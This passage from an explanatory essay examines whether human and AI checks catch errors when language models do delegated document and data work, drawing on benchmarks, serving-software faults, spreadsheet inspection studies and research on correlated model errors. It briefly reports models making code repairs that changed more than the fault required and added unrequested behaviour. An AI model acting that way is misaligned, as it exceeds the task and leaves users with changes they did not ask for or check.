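| No distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The two rows on document length come from a smaller experiment with five fields and no distractor files, so they can be compared with each other but not with the other rows. In that experiment, each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. Distractor files also did more harm as the work went on. Removing them made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's score at first, but raised it by about six points by the end.

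Surprisingly, all four models tested with tools to read files, write files and run code did worse than they did without them, by six points on average. In the main experiment, the models had to write out the whole document again at every step, which gave them many chances to change something by accident. Tools could in principle let a model change only the lines that needed it, but the models still often rewrote entire files, and the extra steps gave them two to five times as much text to read. Laban told VentureBeat that models can't yet write reliable programs on the spot for so many kinds of file, and he recommends narrow tools for each field, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger.

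This setup was deliberately basic. Many coding products give the model a command that replaces one passage without changing the rest of the file. Such a command might have improved the result, so the experiment doesn't establish that tools fail in general.

The variety of edits mattered even more than the tools. GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% of the score when it repeated one edit and its reversal ten times, compared with 66.9% when it worked through different edits on the same set of documents. This is good news for backend automation, where a model typically repeats one job. The invoice model also reads each invoice once instead of editing the same file 20 times, so its errors don't build up inside a single document. The losses after the first round trip are a better guide for a step like that, and they were 3% to 6% for the best three models.

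Microsoft, where all three researchers work, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, and says these figures don't measure whether a task succeeded or a user was satisfied. It adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, but the clarification gives no measurements of such systems.

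### Why Python files survived

Python code was the exception. According to Microsoft, Python files lost less than 1% on average. After 20 interactions, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98% on them, the level that Laban and colleagues count as ready for delegated work. Python was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models reached that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 fields.

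The models' advantage on code more likely comes from training than from software tests, since nobody ran tests between the steps of the main experiment and the models had no tools to run them. A developer can automatically test whether a program works, and can therefore train a model on huge numbers of programming tasks with a clear signal of success or failure. Most recipes and earnings statements can't be tested automatically. Laban and colleagues also found that repetitive, highly structured documents degraded less than ordinary prose, although the effect was small.

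Code also has the benefit of automatic tests. *ProdPilot* (2026) reports ten trials from September in which Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.6 had to fix code that broke a given rule, and an automatic checker decided whether the fix worked. Every fix succeeded on the first attempt, and a full audit found that none broke a rule the code had previously met. These trials show that the arrangement can work, but ten are too few to establish how often it does.

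Tests don't cover everything either, because they detect only the changes their writers thought to look for. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) collected repairs that passed their tests but changed more of the program than the fault required, and some added behaviour nobody had asked for.

So the Thoughtworks article's argument from programming to data processing is weak for another reason, which is that models make fewer silent errors in code than in data processing to begin with. A company that has had good results with AI-written software can't infer that a model will keep a ledger intact.

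### Newer models and ordinary clerical work

Models released since April may well score much higher on DELEGATE-52, but nobody seems to have published their scores. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5% 16 months later. Laban told VentureBeat that if this pace continues, models will soon reach the top of the scale, although he expects companies' own unusual data to keep causing problems.

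Other recent tests suggest the problem persists. *DocOps* (July 2026) found that agents often made edits that looked plausible locally but damaged other parts of the document or didn't do what the task required. Some edits broke a spreadsheet's formulas or validation rules. This kind of damage can be hard to see. If an agent replaces a formula with its current value, for example, the sheet looks the same until someone changes an input.

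*WordEval* (November 2026) tested eight agent systems on edits in Word. Many had trouble with single edits, and even the strongest did worse when it had to combine several. The researchers wrote the test documents to isolate particular functions, so the scores don't predict error rates on ordinary files.

Extracting data from documents is closer to what the invoice model does. RISE, a research-support group at the University of Basel, tests how well models extract authors, dates and publication details from digitised historical sources. Its best recent scores are 82.8 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 82.7 for GPT-6 Astra, barely above the 82.5 of the older Claude Opus 4.7. The score isn't a simple error rate, so it doesn't mean that 17 in 100 records are wrong. Old printed pages are also harder than most modern invoices, but these are real documents and extracting data from them is a common backend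 task.

Two recent runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same task scored 78.7 and 31.6. The difference presumably comes from the settings. If so, a good published score is weak evidence of how well the model will perform in a particular company's installation.

Questions about complicated spreadsheets are harder still. On GDP.xlsx, a test listed in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini 4 Neon scores highest, at 43.1%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 32.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 29.7%. The tasks require an AI to follow evidence across financial models, laboratory results or engineering calculations, so the scores don't show how well it would do simple data entry. Surge AI, which designed the test, sells data to AI developers.

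*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) gave AI workflows the same documents in different file formats and found that the change of format alone caused errors, because the software presents the content to the model differently. Converting every document to the format that had worked best for the task reduced three kinds of inconsistency by 44%, 18% and 49% on average, but didn't eliminate any of them. The finding also suggests an easy check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If a model puts an invoice under "repairs" as a PDF and under "equipment" as a Word file, at least one answer is wrong. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that the category is right, because both could be wrong.

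### Faults in the software that runs the model

Serving software sits between the model and the hardware. It loads the model's parameters, receives requests and runs the calculations as fast as possible. A fault in this software can make a good model give bad answers. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such faults in vLLM and SGLang, two of the most popular open-source serving programs. They collected 90 silent errors from the projects' public bug reports, 48 in vLLM and 42 in SGLang, and analysed the 70 that developers had already resolved.

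The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was a loss of accuracy: the model still wrote text that looked valid but did worse on standard tests. In other cases it produced gibberish, repeated itself endlessly, gave different answers to the same question under different settings, or returned malformed data that later programs couldn't read. Gibberish and malformed data show that something is wrong, so the first premise holds for part of the collection. But the collection contains only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so it probably underrepresents subtle ones.

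The causes were spread across the whole system:

- 30.6% were in the serving program's own logic;
- 25.5% were in the way it had implemented or configured a particular model;
- 24.5% were in the specialised routines that do the heavy calculations on the chips;
- 19.4% came from rounding, with no mistake in the logic at all.

One of the faults affected Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Some of Gemma 3's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, are designed to use only a limited window of nearby text, while others use all the text. vLLM applied the limit to every layer. Gemma 3's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, dropped by nearly 30% with no error or warning. Developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations before they found the cause.

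In an example from Gu and colleagues, a customer orders two sandwiches at $7.50, two bags of chips at $1.50 and two cookies at $1.00, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. Without the fault, the model calculates $20 for the food, $4 for delivery and $29 in total. With the faulty software, it also calculated $15, $3 and $2 for the three items, but added them as 15 + 15 + 15 = 45 and gave a total of $100. Anyone who read the working would see the mistake, but a pipeline that keeps only the final number would record $100, an ordinary price for a catering order.

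Developers most often diagnosed the 70 errors by switching settings on and off or by reducing the problem to a small test, using each method in more than 60% of cases. In about half, they compared the results with those of another program running the same model. The usual reference is Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is slower but which developers trust to follow the model's design.

Ekka, the tool that Gu and colleagues built, automates this comparison. It runs a model in both programs, matches up the corresponding parts and compares the numbers that each part produces. Small differences are normal because both programs round their numbers, so Ekka also runs the reference at full precision and calculates a ratio for each part:

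error ratio = (distance of the tested program from the full-precision result) ÷ (distance of the ordinary reference from the full-precision result)

A ratio near 1 means the tested program is off by no more than normal rounding would explain. In correct parts, 99% of the ratios were below about 1.4, whereas the faulty parts in nine reproduced errors had ratios between 3 and 1,094. Ekka looks for the first part after which the ratio stays high, since later parts inherit the error. On 17 real errors, it found the faulty part at the first attempt 80% of the time, for about $30 per case. It also diagnosed four unresolved errors, and the developers confirmed all four diagnoses.

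Ekka needs an error that someone can reproduce and a trustworthy second program, and it is not suited to hardware corruption. Somebody also has to notice first that the answers have become worse. For Gemma 3, a test with known answers made that possible. A company that updates its serving software can do the same with a few hundred invoices whose categories an accountant has confirmed, running them before and after the update.

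## How many errors people find when they review

The argument's second premise is that a person who reviews a wrong output recognises the error. Testing this requires a detection rate, the share of the errors present that a check finds. An organisation can't calculate that rate from the errors its reviewers catch, because it doesn't know how many they missed. Researchers therefore plant a known number of errors and ask people to find them. Software engineers have done this with programs since the 1970s, and later researchers did it with spreadsheets, which are closer to clerical work.

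Spreadsheets suit the question because most of their errors trigger no warning. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, point out that a programming mistake often causes a crash, whereas a spreadsheet mistake usually just gives a wrong number.

### How often spreadsheets are wrong

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets on their own. On average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong. Programmers do about as well. In four large collections of code inspections from industry, 1.9% to 3.7% of lines contained an error.

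People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Across nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, participants found an average of 60% of the errors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) gives an earlier figure of 63% across eight experiments.

A small error rate per cell can still make the final figure unreliable when each cell's result feeds into the next. If every cell has a chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* linked cells is wrong is

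1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

At Panko's average error rate of 3.9% per cell, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.961²⁵, or 63%, for 25 linked cells and 98% for 100. If a reviewer finds 60% of the errors and corrects those properly, the error rate falls to 0.039 × 0.4, or about 1.6%. The chance that at least one error remains then drops to about a third for 25 cells, but only to 79% for 100.

The formula assumes that errors occur in cells at random, but they probably cluster in the work of careless or hurried people. It is still roughly right for small spreadsheets. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, reports that 51% of the spreadsheets in an earlier set of experiments contained an error. Most of these spreadsheets had 25 to 50 cells, and many of the tasks had error rates near 2%. For spreadsheets of that size and error rate, the formula gives a 40% to 64% chance of at least one error.

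The invoice ledger is less fragile than a chain of formulas, because misfiling one invoice doesn't cause the next to be misfiled. But the year's total for "equipment" adds up thousands of invoices, so it will almost certainly be wrong by some amount even if the model files 99% of them correctly.

Spreadsheets in real use are not obviously better than those from the laboratory. Inspectors found errors in 94% of the 85 operational spreadsheets listed in Panko's 2016 paper. Commercial auditing firms did most of these inspections and spent several days on each spreadsheet. The figure depends heavily on which inspections one includes. Panko's 2000 paper gives only 24% for 367 spreadsheets, but 273 of those came from a single programme of tax audits, in which auditors reported an error only if it meant more tax was due. The inspectors who found errors nearly everywhere looked harder and often counted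 smaller mistakes. Companies may also be more likely to pay for an audit of a spreadsheet they already doubt.

Planted errors might be easier or harder to find than real ones, so Aurigemma and Panko gave students 44 spreadsheets that other students had built, containing 97 real errors. They told the reviewing students only that there might or might not be errors. The reviewers found 54 of the 97, or 56%, close to the rate for planted errors.

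### Which errors people miss

People find 60% of errors on average, but the rate varies widely by type of error. In 2004, Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people with an average of almost seven years of spreadsheet experience to find them. Anderson also ran 11 auditing programs on the same file. Aurigemma and Panko reproduce the results, some of which are below.

| Planted error | Found by people | Found by software |
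|---|---|---|
| A formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| A formula contains the number 25 instead of cell C25 | 55% | 36% |
| A formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Mistyped data | 32% | 0% |
| A total includes values it shouldn't | 17% | 0% |
| A number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| A faulty lookup in a table | 6% | 9% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

More than 40% of these people missed even the easiest errors. Two-thirds missed mistyped data, the error closest to an AI extraction error. Two auditing programs did well when an error had a recognisable form, such as a number stored as text, but they could not tell when a plausible figure was wrong. They did far worse on the students' genuine mistakes than on planted ones, giving only five useful warnings out of 970 opportunities. Most of the genuine mistakes were faults in the student's plan, such as a misunderstanding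 of the task, rather than slips in carrying it out. People found 48% of the planning faults and 69% of the slips.

Omissions are usually the hardest errors to detect. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) describes Carl Martin Allwood's study of students solving mathematical problems. As they worked, the students noticed 83% of their mistakes in execution, such as wrong arithmetic, but none of the steps they had skipped. Skipped steps made up 9% of the errors they committed and 29% of those left at the end. Panko's own inspection experiment also found that people detected omissions much less often than other errors.

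Anderson's results seem to contradict this, because the missing variable was the error people found most often. They probably found it because the formula was still there to look at, and a reader who knew how to calculate the result could see that it was incomplete. If a whole cost is missing from a budget, there is no formula to inspect, so a reviewer can find the omission only by comparing the spreadsheet with the requirements or the source documents.

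Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and about zero for faults in the overall model, including omissions. The order is plausible, but 85% to 99% looks too high for people reviewing someone else's work, because Anderson's participants found only a third of the mistyped data. Unlike someone who has just typed a number, a reviewer doesn't know what number was intended.

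If the model at the invoice company skips a bill, the clerk has no entry to question, although the supplier will eventually ask for its money. If the model files a pump repair under "equipment", the clerk can see the entry, but needs to open the invoice and know the accounting rule that separates repairs from new assets to see that it is wrong.

### Experience and confidence

In the research on human error that Panko reviews, beginners make at most about twice as many errors as experienced people, and people improve little after the first six months. Experience seems to help even less with finding errors. Dennis Galletta and colleagues found in 1993 that people with more spreadsheet experience inspected faster but found no more errors.

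Knowing the subject seems to help reviewers find errors. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports in its review of earlier work that people with accounting expertise found more errors than others in Galletta's experiment. A later experiment by Brian Bishop and Kevin McDaid suggests that experience helps too, since spreadsheet developers from industry found more formula errors than students did. An accountant is therefore probably a better reviewer of cost categories than a clerk who is quick with the software, though neither will find every error.

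Most people don't realise how much they miss. In an experiment by Panko and Featherman, students who had just built a spreadsheet estimated the chance that it contained an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the students had made an error. When the researchers told the class that only 14% had built a spreadsheet without errors and asked who thought they were in that group, well over half raised their hands.

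Panko's explanation is that people remember the errors they found and fixed but are unaware of the ones they missed. A reviewer who catches five mistakes in a morning will feel effective whether there were six or sixty, and a manager who reads the reviewer's log will also think the review was effective.

Many spreadsheet users review their work by looking over the results to see whether they seem reasonable. This is the most common form of review and among the weakest. People miss many errors even when they go through a spreadsheet cell by cell, so Panko calls this quicker look a "whiskey cure", after a popular cold remedy that doesn't work. It takes little effort and is still worth doing, but it shouldn't be the last check. A clerk who skims the day's ledger entries is doing much the same thing.

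Software companies that inspect code formally limit each session to about an hour and about 100 lines, because people find fewer errors when they work faster or longer. They also use teams, because an inspector working alone misses many errors. In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, students working alone found 63% of eight planted errors before they inspected the spreadsheet again in groups.

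### Errors that change nothing

If nearly every large spreadsheet contains errors and businesses still function, perhaps most of the errors don't matter. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) tested this with 25 spreadsheets from five organisations: two consulting companies, a financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet independently, then went through every suspicious cell with the spreadsheet's developer. When the developer confirmed an error, the researchers corrected it and measured how much the most important affected figure changed.

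They found 117 errors in 16 of the spreadsheets and none in the other nine. Correcting 47 of the errors changed nothing, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but the right cell held the same value. They could calculate a nonzero percentage change for 66 errors. Of these 66, 47 changed the figure by less than 10% and four changed it by more than 100%. The largest error in dollar terms exceeded $100 million.

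*In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) adds up the largest error in each workbook and gets more than $259 million. Each amount is the change in a calculated figure, not money lost, so the total is a poor measure of what the errors cost anyone.

Powell and colleagues suggest that developers may watch the results they care about and correct errors that affect them, so the errors that remain are mostly harmless. Some developers already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and had left it because it gave the right answer. If people concentrate on the figures that matter, those who find 60% of errors overall could find a much higher share of the serious ones, which would support the claim that downstream checks catch errors.

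The audits also contain evidence against this. The researchers saw no connection between how much was at stake and how good a spreadsheet was. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled the daily shifts of doctors and nurses, and the staff would have noticed a mistake almost at once. A major financial firm calculated tax liabilities in the billions with spreadsheets that were hard to understand and prone to error. An error with no effect today can also have one later. If a formula points to the wrong cell, but that cell and the right one both contain 5%, the result is correct until someone changes one of them.

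The sample was small, the developers volunteered, and the auditors will have missed some errors too. Still, the study is good evidence that a count of errors overstates the harm. It is less reassuring about automation, because a person who builds a spreadsheet knows which results matter and often rechecks them. A model that files invoices lacks that information unless somebody supplies it, and its mistakes can affect the invoice for a £50 repair or a £500,000 one.

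### Checking an AI's answers

The economist Rigissa Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot*, says the standard reassurance about AI is "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". Someone reviewing an AI's output, unlike someone inspecting a spreadsheet, usually sees a proposed answer before forming an opinion.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task very close to backend data extraction. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Participants had to decide whether a sentence above each table, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", was correct. (Scope 3 emissions are those of a company's suppliers and customers.) The researchers wrote the answers, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on such tables. Only the last seven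 tables counted towards the results, and four of their answers were wrong.

The participants caught 82% of spelling and digit errors, and about 77% of errors in which the AI's figure was in the table but belonged to another year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules were on the screen. These rates come from very few tables, so the exact numbers could easily differ with other documents, but the pattern matches the spreadsheet experiments. The misfiled pump repair belongs with the errors that participants caught least often, because only the entry's meaning is wrong.

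Reviewers can also introduce errors by rejecting correct answers. For a BlackBerry table, the AI's answer was right but depended on a technical distinction between two ways of measuring emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it. In a real pipeline, the others might have replaced the correct figure with a wrong one. Overall, people judged 66% to 68% of answers correctly. Someone who rejected every answer without reading the tables would have scored 57%.

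Beck and colleagues also tested ways of changing the reviewers' behaviour. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected an answer. They rejected fewer answers than the other half, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and accuracy was almost unchanged. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. People with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. On average, participants spent about as long on wrong answers as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so errors didn't generally lead them to check for longer.

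After the first three tables, participants took 48 seconds per table on average. At that speed, checking 2,000 invoices would take almost 27 hours, a full day's work for three or four clerks, who might still miss most of the errors in categories. A company that wanted to save labour would more likely have one clerk look at each invoice for a few seconds.

The participants were online workers with no training in emissions reporting, and experts might do better. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and an existing mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and the others saw one with a single correct answer, for which the fair mark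 was 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. The average gap was therefore about 14% larger with the AI label. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the teachers. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

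Teachers who rated the AI as more competent tended to leave more of the harsh error in place. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, although Goulas and colleagues caution that the differences between groups are uncertain.

The size of the remaining error is more striking than the effect of the label. The suggested mark was three points off, and with either label the teachers' marks were still about 1.5 points from the fair one, even though they had the list of correct answers in front of them. Some may have disagreed that each answer was worth exactly two points. The experiment also had no group that marked the exercise without seeing a suggestion, so it can't show how much the suggested 5 influenced the teachers.

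An earlier experiment, reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, did include people who worked without AI. Participants classified patterns by their proportions of dark and light cells. The task was easy, and people made almost no errors except on one kind of pattern, for which the AI systematically recommended the wrong class. On those patterns, people who had the AI's advice were often wrong, and they made more errors than people who worked without it.

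Warnings may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned that the AI could make mistakes later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. This is a weak measure, since a participant who noticed one error out of twenty would say yes.

### When errors become rare

Errors were common in all these experiments. More than half of the scored AI answers on emissions were wrong, every suggested mark was wrong, and Anderson hid 15 errors in one spreadsheet. The invoice model, by contrast, makes one error in a hundred. Psychologists have described two reasons why people find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

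People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the rare-target effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures that resembled scans of airport luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

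Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) offered a less worrying explanation, that people who press the "no" key hundreds of times in a row may sometimes press it by accident. When they let participants correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. But Wolfe's group later found that in harder searches, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

The effect also occurs among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal work of a breast-screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a separate session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

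The other reason is automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that is usually right. In an experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. They had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. They overlooked far more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all of the failures.

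Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. A clerk who also answers suppliers' emails is like the first group, and the more often the model is right, the more sensible it seems to focus on the emails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes approving every decision by hand as the strongest form of control, but says it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions.

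Both effects predict that reviewers will catch a smaller share of a more accurate system's errors, but fewer errors can still get through in total. Using Wolfe's figures, suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 items. If 500 are wrong and the reviewer misses 7% of them, 35 errors get through. If ten are wrong and the reviewer misses 30%, three get through. The improvement is smaller than it would have been if the reviewer had still missed only 7%, because fewer than one error would then have got through on average.

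Errors may also become harder to spot as models improve. In document-editing tests by Laban and colleagues, weaker models mostly lost content, while stronger ones mostly altered it. A reviewer would then have to find errors that are rarer and look more like correct entries.

The evidence for the prediction is strong in visual search and reasonably good for people who monitor machines. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo (2007) compared levels of reliability and found that people monitored the more reliable system less well. For reviewing documents, the prediction is plausible but largely untested. The emissions experiment comes closest to testing it. The AI's first three answers were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest, and this made no difference to how many errors people caught afterwards. Three right answers are evidently not enough to make a reviewer complacent.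 But the task had only ten tables, and errors were frequent in the part that counted. A proper test would have people review a model's output for weeks, with a 1% error rate for one group and 10% for another.

The detection rates from these experiments are more likely to be too high than too low for a clerk who has to find 20 wrong entries among 2,000 and has other work to do.

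## Whether several checks add up

The argument's third premise is that several imperfect checks together catch what one misses, and simple arithmetic seems to support it. For example, if a clerk misses half of the misfiled invoices, that may not matter much if an accountant, a budget holder and an auditor all look at the ledger later.

If the first check finds a share *d*₁ of the errors, it leaves 1 − *d*₁. If the second finds a share *d*₂ of those, it leaves (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂), and so on. The share that at least one of *k* checks finds is therefore

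1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)…(1 − *d*ₖ)

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of inspectors who each find 70% of the defects. Two of them would find 91%, and three would find 97.3%. By the same calculation, even four checks that each find only 40% would together find 87%. At the invoice company, three checks that each find 70% would reduce the 20 misfiled invoices a day to about one every two days.

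The formula holds only if the checks are independent, meaning that when one check misses an error, the others are no more likely to miss it. Assigning the checks to separate people who never speak to each other doesn't guarantee independence.

### Three inspectors and eight errors

In Panko's 1999 experiment, 60 students working alone found an average of 63% of the eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. They then inspected it again in 20 groups of three. If each student had an independent 63% chance of catching each error, a group of three should find 1 − 0.37³, or 95%, of them. The groups found 83%, so they missed more than three times as many errors as predicted.

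When the groups met, they found no new errors and only pooled those their members had already found. One group even left out an error that a member had found alone. Panko therefore questions whether the meeting is necessary, since merging the three members' lists would have worked as well.

The likeliest reason for the gap is that some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each inspector has a 0.76 chance of finding any of the easy errors, which make up 80% of the total, and a 0.11 chance of finding any of the hard ones, which make up the other 20%. Then

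- one inspector finds 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 63%;
- three inspectors find 0.8 × (1 − 0.24³) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.89³) = 85%.

These probabilities are chosen to fit, and others would fit too. But the inspectors in this model don't influence each other, and together they still find well under 95% of the errors. More than 90% of the errors that all three miss are hard ones, which a fourth inspector of the same kind is unlikely to find. Ten inspectors would find 94%, slightly less than the formula predicts for three.

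The shortfall comes from differences between the errors, not from a mixture of good and bad inspectors. If only the inspectors differed, and they joined groups at random, the average share of errors that a whole group misses would still be 0.37³.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tried to get independent checks by having separate people write the same program, an approach called N-version programming. A computer runs all the versions on the same input and accepts the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently.

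Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students had instructions not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already run several million tests.

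The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times the expected number. In two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. One task, for instance, was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180° if that point is in the middle and 0° if it is at an end, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Shared teaching doesn't seem to be the reason, because all the common faults the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities.

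Knight and Leveson suggest that parts of the problem were hard for everyone, and the students' own lists of difficulties were surprisingly similar. Alternatively, programmers may make many individual mistakes as well as shared ones, but the compiler and early tests remove most of the individual ones and leave the shared ones. If so, a check late in a pipeline is less likely to catch the errors that reach it than the same check would be early on, because those errors are the ones that similar checks tend to miss.

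Comparing versions was still useful. By the researchers' counts, at least one program failed in about 16,500 tests. In 92% of these only one failed, so comparing it with any other version would have exposed the fault. One bad program accounted for half of all the failures, which raises this percentage. Comparison might also have caught some of the shared failures, since two programs can give different wrong answers. The experiment used students and programs of about 1,000 lines at most, so the factor of ten may not apply to other software.

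### Language models that make the same mistakes

N-version programming was expensive because each extra version cost about as much as the first. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. A company can just as easily have a second model file each invoice and look at the cases where the two disagree. This exposes the first model's error unless the second gives the same wrong answer.

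In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

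Agreement above chance is not surprising in itself, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would presumably agree more often than chance too. Models from the same company shared more errors, as one would expect. It is more worrying that more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to almost every question that both got wrong. So a company that replaces both its models with more accurate ones will have fewer errors, but comparing the models' answers may catch a smaller share of them.

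Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. The grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that comes from earlier research on other questions.

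### AI reviewers and planted errors

A shared blind spot matters less if the reviewers are good. Most measurements use scientific papers, and the scores have risen quickly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, and the best model found 21.1% of the errors. Later that year, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in machine-learning papers to make 713 test cases, and GPT-5 located the error in 39.1% of them when it could name ten suspicious passages.

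*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, June 2026) reused only the 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science in the first of these collections. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading. It found 89.7%, or 26 of the 29, as part of a system that splits each paper into sections, has the model examine each one at length and then combines the reports. The marking was less strict than in 2025, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 21.1%. The errors had also led to public corrections or retractions, which may have been in the model's training data.

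The most useful test of the third premise gives many reviewers the same errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewers, some of which were the same model with different settings. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, the weakest commercial tool found 30, and all 11 together found 93.

That is a large gain over 71, but the formula predicted that only about one error in 6,500 would remain. Seven remained, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. People inspecting spreadsheets are also weak at spotting omissions. Running one model three times over the same papers found no additional errors.

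Refine.ink, a commercial tool, found only 57 errors and did not have the second-highest score, but it added more to GPT-5.5's list than any other system did because it found different errors.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports similar overall scores from a larger test in November, with 357 errors in 30 papers. The best system for astrophysics papers found 71% of the errors, and the best for machine learning papers found 81%. According to Litvak, the best set-up in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found 71.6% of errors. Current AI reviewers therefore find about the same share of planted errors in papers as people find in spreadsheets, or somewhat more, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Newer AI systems than those tested were available by December and may score higher.

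### The Claude Code fault of March 2026

Experiments with planted errors usually test one kind of check at a time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a real fault that many kinds of checks missed.

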